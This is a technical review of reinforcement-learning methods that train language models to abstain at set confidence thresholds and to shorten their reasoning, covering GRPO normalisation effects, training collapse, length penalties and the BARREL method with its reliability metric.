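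A hospital and a trivia app need different confidence thresholds for answering, and training a separate model for each is expensive. Stating the threshold in the prompt would be simpler, but models don't seem to act on it without suitable training. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. In most cases the models still abstained less than 1% of the time, and their error rates hardly changed.

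An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), tried to train models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold given in the prompt, a goal known as behavioural calibration. It picked a new threshold t for each training question and used GRPO with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. According to He and colleagues, the model's rate of wrong answers stayed about the same whatever the threshold, and they found the same when they tried to reproduce ERT. Mohamadi and colleagues had argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every threshold, but He and colleagues attribute the failure to the way GRPO calculates advantages.

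If a group contains only two kinds of outcome, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Take a group with 6 correct and 2 wrong answers:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Advantages with the division (correct, wrong) | Advantages without it (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | +0.58, −1.73 | +0.28, −0.83 |
| 90% | 9 | +0.58, −1.73 | +2.50, −7.50 |

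With the division, the model receives the same signal at both thresholds. Only groups that contain all three of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions can reflect the size of the penalty. These groups were rare and became rarer during training.

He and colleagues therefore subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, questions with high thresholds can dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. To control this, they multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the threshold unchanged, and raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. With b fixed at 0, the abstention rate fluctuated sharply, and with b fixed at 1, the model didn't learn to tell the thresholds apart.

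The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics and factual questions. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the smaller model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and about 49% at a threshold of 90%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers restored the division by the standard deviation, the abstention rates for different thresholds were nearly the same again, which is good evidence for their explanation.

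The model follows the threshold but often falls short of it, reaching 81%, for example, when asked for 90%. The shortfall is worst on hard factual questions. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short facts, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the questions it answered averaged 37 points below the target, about the same shortfall as for a model trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. It abstained more than that model but still answered too many questions incorrectly. A reward can only set the threshold, and the model still needs some internal sign of which answers are likely to be wrong.

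He and colleagues compared their method with RLCR by hiding RLCR's answers whenever the stated confidence was below the threshold. On a score that counts both correctness and how many questions the model answered, RLCR did better with a 4-billion-parameter model, and their method did better with a 30-billion-parameter one. Their method also allows finer control. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 10%, so moving the threshold from 72% to 78% did not change which answers were hidden.

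### How training can collapse

Once a model always answers or always abstains, it produces no examples of the other behavior for the reward to reinforce. The binary reward in the TruthRL experiments pushed models towards always answering. Penalties for wrong answers can push models towards always abstaining, as happened in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments at λ = 20.

Che and colleagues explain how this second collapse can silence a model even on questions it can answer. Let s be the probability that the model answers a question instead of abstaining, and write it as s = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a number that training adjusts. Training also includes an anchor, the penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Let β be the strength of the anchor and v₀ the value of v in the reference copy. The total push on v is

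$$s(1-s)\,\big[\,p-\lambda(1-p)-\beta(v-v_0)\,\big].$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the expected reward for answering, and the last is the anchor's pull back towards the starting point. The factor s(1 − s) multiplies both, and it is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. So when the model has nearly stopped answering, neither the reward for correct answers nor the anchor does much to restore its old behaviour.

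If v could change separately for each question, this would do little harm, because the model would become more likely to answer questions with a high p. But in a language model, the same parameters influence the decision on every question. Suppose λ is 4.5, so the threshold is 82%, and the model gets 60% of the training questions right. Answering everything earns an average of 0.6 − 4.5 × 0.4 = −1.2 per question, and abstaining on everything earns 0. The quickest way to raise the reward is to answer less often overall, which lowers s even on questions the model knows. The average reward still rises from −1.2 towards zero, so the training looks successful.

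GRPO adds a further distortion once the model rarely answers. A group of eight responses then typically contains at most one answer. The advantage of a lone answer is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty. The effective confidence threshold for answering is therefore 50% instead of the 82% the trainers chose.

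Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for abstaining. The researchers tracked 500 questions outside the training set that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from almost 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge.

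A control experiment removed the rewards for the hard training questions and kept everything else the same. The probability of answering stayed near 100%, which shows that the hard questions had caused the collapse. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, and then partly recovered.

The researchers chose a mix of training questions on which answering everything would lose points, but not every such mix leads to a collapse. Before Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without documents, it answered 31% of the CRAG test questions correctly and 48% wrongly, so its answers lost more points than they gained under their reward. After training, it abstained on 66% of the questions but still answered 25% correctly. Che and colleagues suggest that methods like TruthRL avoid the problem partly because their penalty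 is only 1, and GRPO's distortion makes no difference at that value.

The proposed fix removes abstention from training. The model must answer every question, and its reward combines correctness, counted double, with the Brier score of a confidence estimate. The threshold for abstaining applies only when people use the model. Because the model never chooses whether to abstain during training, no factor like s(1 − s) can make the training signal vanish. On the same mix of questions, the share that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

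This confidence estimate came from a small added component that read the model's internal state. Che and colleagues did not test confidence stated in words, or a model that reasons first and abstains in its own words at the end. Such a model does not make a single choice at the first token, so it may collapse less readily or in a different way.

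## How can training shorten reasoning, and how does that affect abstention?

Fine-tuning can shorten a reasoning model's responses by a third or more, often with only a small change in accuracy. Researchers either train the model to imitate its own short solutions or lower the reward for long ones. They have tested these methods mainly on questions that have answers, so the effect on abstention must be inferred from the rewards. A length penalty favors abstaining when it takes fewer tokens than answering, but the penalty can also cut off reasoning that would have led to the answer.

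### Imitating short solutions

The simplest method is SFT on the model's own best work. Trainers sample several responses o₁, …, oₙ to a problem and keep the shortest correct one,

$$o^* = \arg\min_{o_i \text{ correct}} L(o_i),$$

where L counts tokens. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, sampled eight responses to each of their mathematics problems and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the shortest correct ones. Over seven benchmarks, the average length fell by 9%, from 8,295 tokens to 7,536, and accuracy hardly moved (69.9% to 69.7%).

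This selection drops every problem on which all eight attempts failed, so none of the examples show a model declining to answer. SFT on examples like these may make a model less likely to abstain, as seems to have happened with Tülu on problems with missing context.

The researchers saved more tokens with GRPO and a penalty for continuing after the correct answer first appears. If that happens after L_first tokens, a correct response loses

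$$\lambda\,\frac{L - L_{\text{first}}}{L},$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A 2,000-token response that first reaches the answer at token 1,200 loses 0.4λ. A model that corrects an early mistake loses nothing for the detour. With this penalty and no SFT, the average length fell to 6,303 tokens and accuracy to 68.8%.

Starting with SFT on the shortest solutions gave almost the same result, 6,344 tokens and 69.0%. Rakotonirina and colleagues prefer the combination because it does better on a score that merges accuracy and length. However, the original model's average on that score is 71.6, higher than its accuracy of 69.9%, which is impossible under the score's definition. The penalty applies only to correct responses, so it doesn't encourage a model to stop when a question has no answer.

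### Putting a price on tokens

A uniform length penalty treats every question alike. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) writes its general form as the reward for correctness minus a function of length. A simple version charges a rate c for each token above an allowance L₀:

$$R = r - c\,\max(0,\; L - L_0).$$

Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 for each token beyond an allowance of 200. A 2,200-token answer then loses 0.0001 × 2,000 = 0.2. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the extra 2,000 tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. If a wrong answer scores −1, a gain of more than 10 points is enough, because each point of accuracy adds twice as much to the expected reward.

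The strength of the penalty therefore matters a lot. *ConciseRL* (Dumitru, Peteleaza et al., 2025) tested an existing penalty at five strengths on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. This penalty compares each response with others to the same question, so it isn't strictly uniform, but a single number, α, sets its strength for every question. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Strength α | Accuracy | Length, compared with the original model |
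|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 49.8% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 49.3% | 44% |
| 0.4 | 47.6% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 43.5% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 23.2% | 14% |

The mildest penalty halved response length and raised accuracy. The strongest penalty cut responses on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, to about 1% of their original length and lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 16.1%.

### Adapting the pressure to each question

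A fixed rate can be too strict for hard problems and too lenient for easy ones. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *HAPO*, instead compare each response with the shortest correct one that the model has produced for the same problem earlier in training. Let h be the length of that record. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus a length term ℓ:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} \max(f,\,-0.7) & \text{if correct} \\ \min(f,\,0) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases} \qquad f = \cos\!\left(\min\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{h},\; \pi\right)\right)$$

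If the record is 500 tokens, a correct answer of 167 tokens earns a reward of 1.87 and becomes the new record, while a correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns 0.3. A wrong answer earns 0 if it is shorter than the record and a negative reward if it is longer, so every correct answer earns more than any wrong one.

HAPO cut R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average length on three mathematics tests by 49%, from 7,710 tokens to 3,937, while accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.2%. In a control run that dropped the length term and rewarded only correct answers, length still fell to 5,674 tokens, and accuracy rose to 66.0%. Compared with that run, including the length term reduced length by a further 31% but lowered accuracy by almost 4 points.

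When the model has never solved a problem, HAPO has no record for it and sets the length term to zero. This avoids penalizing long reasoning on hard problems, but it also does nothing to shorten reasoning on questions the model can't answer.

Token budgets are another way to adapt. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, measured how many tokens the original model spent reasoning about each training problem and set a budget accordingly:

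| Original reasoning | Budget |
|---|---|
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 128 tokens |
| 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Over 16,384 tokens | None |

These budgets apply to the roughly 60% of problems that the original model solved. Of the others, half get a looser budget that matches their original length and half get none. The prompt states the budget, and the reward for a response in the right format is

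$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.4\cdot\mathbf{1}[L > B] - 0.4\cdot\mathbf{1}[L < 0.2\,L_{\text{base}} \text{ or } L > 1.2\,L_{\text{base}}],$$

where B is the budget, L_base is the original length, and **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages the model from writing almost nothing.

Users of the trained model can choose among several reasoning modes. FastThink is the shortest mode that still includes reasoning. In this mode, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B shortened its reasoning on the MATH competition problems from 7,866 tokens to 2,719, and its accuracy rose from 80.6% to 83.5%. The 7-billion-parameter version shortened its reasoning more, from 7,838 tokens to 1,478, but its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.2%.

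Both models still wrote far more than 128 tokens on average. One reason may be that the two deductions conflict. If the original model used 4,000 tokens on a problem, the budget is 128 but the lower limit is 800, so every response incurs at least one deduction.

### Judging conciseness instead of counting tokens

A short response can still waste words, and a long one may need all of its steps. In their own method, Dumitru and colleagues have GPT-4.1 mini score the conciseness of the reasoning from 1 to 10. With A equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s for the score, the reward is

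$$R = A \cdot \frac{s}{10}.$$

Average accuracy over the same five benchmarks rose from 45.3% to 49.3%, and responses shrank to 34% of their original length. The ordinary penalty with α = 0.2 reached the same accuracy with responses at 44% of their original length, so the judge was a moderate improvement.

The choice of judge acts as a setting, and its effect is harder to predict than that of α, although the researchers present the absence of settings to tune as an advantage. Replacing the judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash cut the length to 12%, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left it at 44%. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) avoids calling a large judge during training by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model to give similar scores.

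Multiplying by A ensures that a short wrong answer gets no reward. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes its reward for conciseness depend on correctness for the same reason.

### How ordinary training lengthens wrong answers

Reinforcement learning may itself have caused some of the length that these methods remove. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) argues that wrong answers push a model to write more even when the reward ignores length, and supports this with a mathematical analysis of proximal policy optimization (PPO) and GRPO.

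GRPO's usual formula averages over the tokens in each response, so each token in a response with advantage A and L tokens gets a weight of A/L. In a group with 2 correct and 6 wrong responses, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The weight per token is then −0.00058 for a wrong response of 1,000 tokens, but only −0.00014 for one of 4,000, so training discourages each token of the longer response a quarter as strongly. Among correct responses, the same division favours the shorter ones.

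When every response in the group is wrong, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference copy remains. To study this case, Fatemi and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO on four olympiad problems, and its responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suspect this happened because shorter responses get a smaller drift penalty.

Their remedy is a brief second round of training on problems that the model sometimes solves. They used PPO on only eight such problems, with no length term, and cut the same model's average length from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, entirely because of a 12.5-point gain on multiple-choice science questions. On the three mathematics tests, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points.

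In HAPO's control run, rewarding correctness alone shortened responses by 26%, which supports the main claim. The tiny training set looks less reliable, since even the full HAPO reward shortened responses by only 8% when Huang and colleagues trained on 100 problems instead of 2,000. They used GRPO, and the two experiments also differed in training duration.

Unless the reward gives credit for abstaining, an unanswerable question is an extreme case of a problem the model never solves.

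### Choosing the data, reward and optimisation

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used about 200,000 GPU hours to compare ways to shorten reasoning in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*. Most runs trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer of at most 4,000 tokens and 0 for anything else. Length fell quickly at the start of training and then levelled off, after which the model became more accurate within the new limit.

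The researchers split the training problems by whether the model solved them in more than half of eight attempts. Training on the easier problems was stable and did about as well on AIME 2025 as training on all of them. Training on the harder ones made the reasoning collapse. The researchers attribute the collapse to the scarcity of correct answers and a length penalty on wrong ones. Scarcity is the better explanation under this reward, because a wrong answer earns zero at any length.

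They also tried leaving some of the zero-reward responses out of training. With the wrong answers left out, training contrasted only short correct responses, which earned 1, with long correct ones, which earned 0. The model learned to associate short responses with success, and after about 400 steps it stopped reasoning almost entirely. Wu and colleagues call this the "short is correct" trap. Leaving out only the long correct responses made the model more accurate but also more verbose.

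The best trade-off came from stopping every sampled response at 4,000 tokens. This made the wrong responses much shorter, so length was a weaker clue to which responses were right. A similar problem could arise when a model learns to abstain, if most of the rewarded responses are short abstentions and most of the penalised ones are long wrong answers. The researchers did not test this.

They trained the model on responses that slightly older versions of itself had written. This sped up training, but with the oldest responses the model's choice of tokens became much more random after 400 steps, and its correct responses started to lengthen again. They therefore recommend using fresh responses, especially for larger models. Sampling 24 responses per problem instead of 8 improved results in mathematics but made little difference in programming.

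The researchers then applied their recipe to seven Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, responses became 15% to 47% shorter, and average accuracy stayed the same or rose for every model. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, response length fell from 9,100 tokens to 4,800 and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 46.7%. For three of the seven models, however, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts fell. These drops amount to only one or two of the test's 30 problems per model, but they suggest that a model trained to be brief can stop solving some problems it used to solve only occasionally.

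The token limit used in testing also affects which method looks best. In the same study, an aggressive length penalty did best with a limit of 2,000 tokens per response but did badly with a limit of 32,000.

### How a length penalty moves the abstention threshold

The following is a derivation from the definitions of the rewards, not an experimental result. As before, r_c, r_a and r_w are the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, and p is the chance that the model's answer is correct. Suppose that answering takes L_ans tokens and abstaining takes L_abs, both above the allowance, at a rate of c per token. Answering then earns more on average if

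$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w + c\,(L_{\text{ans}} - L_{\text{abs}})}{r_c - r_w}.$$

With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and no length penalty, answering earns more than abstaining on average when the chance of being correct is above 50%. If the penalty is 0.0001 per token and abstaining saves 1,200 tokens, this threshold rises to (1 + 0.12)/2 = 56%. The table applies the formula to other rewards, and to a model that needs 1,200 more tokens to abstain than to answer.

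| Rewards (correct, abstained, wrong) | No penalty | Abstaining saves 1,200 tokens | Abstaining takes 1,200 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, −1 | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| +1, −0.5, −1 | 25% | 31% | 19% |
| +1, 0, 0 | 0% | 12% | Always answer |

The last column matters because many reasoning models write more when a premise is missing. If a model abstains only after a long search for the missing number, a length penalty encourages it to guess sooner.

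In the last row, abstaining gets no correctness reward, but the length penalty alone makes it worthwhile when the model is less than 12% sure. This threshold returns to zero if the model can guess in as few tokens as it takes to abstain, because the penalty favors any short response.

GRPO can greatly amplify a small length penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Under the rewards in the last row, if a group has seven wrong answers of 2,200 tokens and one abstention of 1,000 tokens, their rewards differ only by a length deduction of 0.12. After the division, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the penalty per token were ten times lower, or if a 1,000-token wrong guess replaced the abstention.

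The effect is different when length or conciseness counts only for correct answers. In ConciseRL, a correct answer always gets a positive reward and an abstention gets zero, so the model should always guess. If trainers gave wrong answers −1 and kept abstentions at 0, the confidence threshold for answering would become 1/(1 + s/10), where s is the conciseness score. The threshold would be 56% for a score of 8 and 67% for a score of 5, so the model would need to be more confident in an answer that required wordier reasoning.

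### When cutting reasoning creates uncertainty

This derivation treats p as fixed, but reasoning can change it. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of being right after 200 tokens and a 70% chance after 1,400. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and an allowance of 200 tokens, its choices earn the following on average:

| Rate per token | Answer after 200 tokens | Answer after 1,400 tokens | Abstain after 200 tokens |
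|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | −0.10 | +0.28 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0 |

At the highest rate, the model does best to abstain immediately. It is uncertain because it skipped reasoning that would have let it answer with 70% confidence. In this example, immediate abstention is the best choice at any rate above about 0.00033.

After SABER training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 85.5% of the MATH problems with no reasoning, 87.2% with 1,478 tokens, 91.2% with 2,557 and 92.9% with 5,763. If a correct answer received 1, a wrong one received 0, and each token above 200 deducted 0.0001, the deduction would exceed the average gain at all three lengths. The longest reasoning raised accuracy by 7.4 points, which would add 0.074 to the average reward, but the deduction would be about 0.56. Reasoning probably helps far more than average on some hard problems, and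 a uniform penalty would discourage it there too.

Extra reasoning helps less once a response has gone wrong. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared responses to the same question and found that the correct ones were usually shorter, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain why wrong answers are longer. *Re²* (2026) suggests that poor early steps are one cause. It cut off wrong responses after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had models continue from there. For most of these responses, continuing from even the first 20% made the models significantly less accurate than starting afresh, and longer openings reduced accuracy further.

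Stopping a response that began badly therefore loses little, provided that the model then abstains or starts again, but stopping one that is still on course can lose a correct answer. A penalty based only on length penalizes each token equally in both cases.

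## How does one method, BARREL, train both habits on factual questions?

BARREL shortens reasoning without a length penalty. It first trains a model on written examples of reasoning that ends in either an answer or "I don't know", then uses a ternary reward to teach it when to use each ending. Yang and colleagues presented the method in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It greatly reduced wrong answers in three small reasoning models. Two of them lost almost no correct answers, while the third's share of correct answers fell by 6.5 percentage points.

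### From labelled questions to written examples

The training questions come from three public datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google). Yang and colleagues first sort the questions into known and unknown by sampling the model's answers. GPT-4 then writes a chain of thought for each question in one of two forms.

For a known question, the reasoning gives some background, states the correct answer with evidence, checks rival answers and confirms the first one. In a sample from GPT-4's instructions, the question is which William wrote *Lord of the Flies*. The reasoning arrives at William Golding, rules out Shakespeare, Faulkner and Blake, and returns to Golding. This form is meant to prevent second-thought spiralling, since the model checks alternatives but keeps the answer it found.

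If a question is outside the model's knowledge, the reasoning goes through several candidate answers, finds too little evidence for any of them and ends with "Sorry, I don't know". In the sample, the question is where Meta has its headquarters, and the reasoning rejects New York, Houston and Seattle for lack of evidence before declining to answer. This form is meant to reduce last-minute guessing.

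The model learns both forms through SFT, with about three known questions for each unknown one. GRPO then trains the fine-tuned model further, using eight responses per question. A correct answer earns +1, abstaining −0.5 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above 25%. The reward doesn't depend on the known and unknown labels, but the researchers used them to keep a ratio of two to one in the GRPO data.

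The reward does not depend on the number of tokens in a response. Training cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, but the original models averaged fewer than 700 on the test questions, so this limit probably affected few responses.

### One question at each stage

The researchers' table compares R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers to the same questions after different kinds of training. The second column gives the original model's answers when the prompt allowed it to abstain, and the third gives the answers of a copy fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

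| Question (correct answer) | Original model | Fine-tuned on R1's reasoning | BARREL after SFT | BARREL after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who composed *Turandot*? (Puccini) | Prokofiev | Verdi | I don't know | Puccini |
| What colour is Parfait d'Amour? (purple) | Golden | White | I don't know | I don't know |
| Which island has Reina Sofia Airport? (Tenerife) | Crete | Tenerife | Gran Canaria | Tenerife |

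On the *Turandot* question, the original model mentioned Puccini and dismissed him. After SFT, the model considered Mozart, Beethoven and Puccini, but declined to answer because it could not confirm Puccini without more concrete evidence. After GRPO, the model considered Puccini first, then Verdi and other composers. It recalled nothing that connected Verdi or the others to the opera and answered Puccini, which showed that the SFT model's refusal was a false abstention.

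GRPO thus turned an abstention into a correct answer without adding any facts to the training examples. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often each change happens.

### Results on three sets of questions

The test used 1,000 questions from each dataset. The table gives averages over all three. Plain GRPO rewards only correct answers and skips the SFT stage.

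| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, original | 28.1% | 71.7% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned on R1's reasoning | 38.4% | 60.7% | 0.9% |
| Plain GRPO | 47.2% | 52.5% | 0.3% |
| BARREL | 40.7% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | 18.1% | 81.2% | 0.7% |
| Plain GRPO | 28.7% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| BARREL | 28.3% | 25.5% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 42.0% | 57.6% | 0.4% |
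| Plain GRPO | 50.6% | 49.2% | 0.2% |
| BARREL | 50.5% | 19.6% | 29.9% |

Compared with plain GRPO, BARREL cut the Llama model's wrong answers by about 23 percentage points and its correct answers by 6.5. Under BARREL's rewards, turning a correct answer into an abstention lowers the reward by 1.5, while turning a wrong answer into one raises it by only 0.5. The gains and losses therefore nearly cancel, with an average reward per question of −0.04 for BARREL and −0.05 for plain GRPO. The benefit would be larger for a user who wants wrong answers penalized more heavily. For the two Qwen models, the benefit is clear under either scoring, because their accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

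The models abstained most on NQ-Open, where they could answer the smallest share of questions correctly. Each cell below gives the rounded percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions after BARREL training.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48 / 28 / 23 | 53 / 31 / 17 | 21 / 30 / 49 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22 / 24 / 54 | 51 / 36 / 14 | 13 / 17 / 71 |
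| Qwen3-8B | 56 / 14 / 31 | 69 / 21 / 10 | 27 / 24 / 49 |

The Llama model's largest loss was also on NQ-Open, where plain GRPO had reached 31% correct.

The paper's abstract reports that BARREL raised the Llama model's "reliability", a score that combines correct answers and abstentions, from 39.33% to 61.48% (the results table gives 61.58%). The 39.33% is the score of the copy fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. The untrained model scored 28.33%, and the model trained with plain GRPO scored 47.50%.

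The closest competitor, at 55.29%, was plain GRPO combined with a classifier that read the model's internal activations and replaced doubtful answers with "I don't know". Its accuracy, 40.3%, was nearly the same as BARREL's, but it answered 41.3% of all questions wrongly, compared with BARREL's 29.6%. But the classifier was poor. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would rate the right one higher only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a better classifier might close much of the gap.

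### What the reliability score rewards

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, introduced this score to evaluate models trained to decline unknown questions. Let a be the share of questions answered correctly and r the share on which the model abstains. Truthfulness, the share of responses that aren't wrong, is then a + r. The score is a weighted average of truthfulness and accuracy, in which truthfulness has weight 1 − r:

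$$\text{Rel} = (1-r)(a+r) + r\,a = a + r(1-r).$$

So reliability is accuracy plus a bonus of r(1 − r). The bonus is zero for a model that always or never abstains, and reaches its maximum of 25 points for a model that abstains on half the questions. Xu and colleagues wanted a score that would push models that rarely answer to try more often, and models that nearly always answer to be more careful.

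The bonus depends on how many questions the model declines and not on which ones. Suppose a model replaces a few more of its answers with abstentions, and a share q of those answers were correct. The score rises if

$$q < 1 - 2r.$$

A model that has never abstained can therefore raise its score by declining questions that it gets right 90% of the time. Once it abstains on 30% of questions, declining another helps only if it would get that question right less than 40% of the time. At 50%, declining a question it would get wrong no longer raises the score, and beyond that it lowers the score. A model that knows nothing scores highest by declining half the questions and answering the rest wrongly, which earns 25 points, while declining them all earns zero.

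Random abstention can account for nearly half of BARREL's lead in reliability over plain GRPO on the Llama model. If the model trained with plain GRPO replaced a random 26% of its answers with "I don't know", its reliability would rise from 47.5 to about 54.2. Accuracy on attempted questions is a better check, because random abstention leaves it unchanged on average. For the Llama model, this accuracy was 58% after BARREL and 47% after plain GRPO, so BARREL's abstentions were far from random.

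Pooling the datasets also raises the reliability score. The published 61.58 comes from applying the formula to the averages over all three datasets, while scoring each dataset separately and then averaging gives 59.6. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, averaging the separate scores instead lowers reliability from 53.1 to 47.3.

Yang and colleagues repeated the Llama training with five random seeds. Reliability averaged 61.4 with a standard deviation of 1.0, but truthfulness had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus truthfulness, so it varied by the same amount. Reliability probably varied less because the runs that abstained less also answered more questions correctly.

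### Why BARREL needs both stages

Separate runs with the Llama model removed one component at a time:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 31.9% | 50.2% | 17.9% |
| GRPO with the abstention reward, no SFT | 49.9% | 47.1% | 3.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO without the abstention reward | 48.9% | 50.2% | 0.9% |
| Full BARREL | 40.7% | 29.6% | 29.7% |

Without SFT, the reward has almost no abstentions to reinforce, since the original model abstained on only 0.2% of the test questions. SFT raised the rate to 17.9%, and at that rate most groups of eight responses would include at least one abstention.

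Without the abstention reward, declining earns the same −1 as a wrong answer, and GRPO removed nearly all the abstentions that SFT had taught. Shi and colleagues found the same loss of abstentions after training on solvable mathematics. When Yang and colleagues set the reward for abstaining too high, the model declined too many questions.

SFT alone answers half of all questions wrongly, and the share it answers correctly is 9 points lower than the full method's. Raising the share of known questions in the SFT data reduced false abstentions but also led to more wrong answers.

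### How much shorter the reasoning became

The table gives average tokens per response, measured on the same test questions.

| Model | Original | After SFT | After GRPO | Correct answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 522 | 476 | 455 | 421, 442 | 561, 458 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 458 | 489 | 429 | 362, 429 | 484, 440 |
| Qwen3-8B | 676 | 479 | 433 | 477, 414 | 826, 430 |

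Average answer length fell by 13%, 6% and 36% in the three models. These reductions are small compared with those from the methods in the previous section, and correct answers became longer in two of the models. BARREL mostly removed the difference in length between right and wrong answers. Wrong answers were 33% to 73% longer than right ones before training and 3% to 4% longer afterward.

Most of the shortening happened during SFT, after which all three models averaged 476 to 489 tokens, probably because they had learned the same routine of recalling facts, going through a few candidates and concluding. GRPO then removed another 21 to 60 tokens. Other researchers have found that GRPO can shorten responses even when it rewards only correctness. The comparison here leaves out plain GRPO, so it can't show how much the abstention reward contributed.

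Abstaining doesn't appear to save tokens. After training, Qwen3-8B averaged 414 tokens for correct answers, 430 for wrong ones and 433 overall, so its abstentions must have averaged more than 433. The model still works through several candidates before it abstains, which may be reasonable for an unknown question, since a later candidate could be right.

The pattern that BARREL corrects may also be specific to factual questions. On an instruction-following test, the original Llama model wrote 496 tokens when it was right and 501 when it was wrong.

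### Tests on other questions

Yang and colleagues tested the two distilled models on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA. Each model could answer only about 3% of them, and after BARREL training both declined to answer most of them. They also declined over 96% of 500 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, although the training data contained nothing similar. The SelfAware dataset includes matters of taste, imaginary situations and questions without a scientific consensus.

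Almost every question in these two samples called for abstaining, so both results have the same weakness as the earlier results for the models trained on unanswerable mathematics. The false abstentions on NQ-Open show that BARREL models can also decline questions they should answer.

One result, however, suggests that training on factual questions alone leaves mathematical ability intact. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 85.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, before training and 86.8% after. The Llama model went from 81.8% to 81.0%, but its result doesn't support the same conclusion because the researchers had added mathematics problems to its training data.

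Models trained with BARREL are not very consistent about when they abstain. When the researchers asked each question four times, the Llama model answered on some attempts and abstained on others for 19.4% of the questions, and Qwen3-8B did so for 14.9%. Yang and colleagues compare the 19.4% with the original Llama model, which switched between right and wrong answers on 31.9% of questions, and conclude that BARREL made the output more consistent. However, the two figures measure different things, because the 19.4% leaves out any questions on which the BARREL model switched between right and wrong answers.

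### Can a model learn doubt from pretended ignorance?

For the unknown questions, GPT-4's instructions included the correct answer but told it to pretend not to know and to review some incorrect answers without mentioning the correct one. Every candidate in these examples should therefore be wrong, so GPT-4 could safely reject them all. A model that imitates the examples isn't given the correct answer, and it may learn to write that it lacks evidence whether or not it knows the answer, as the fine-tuned model did with Puccini.

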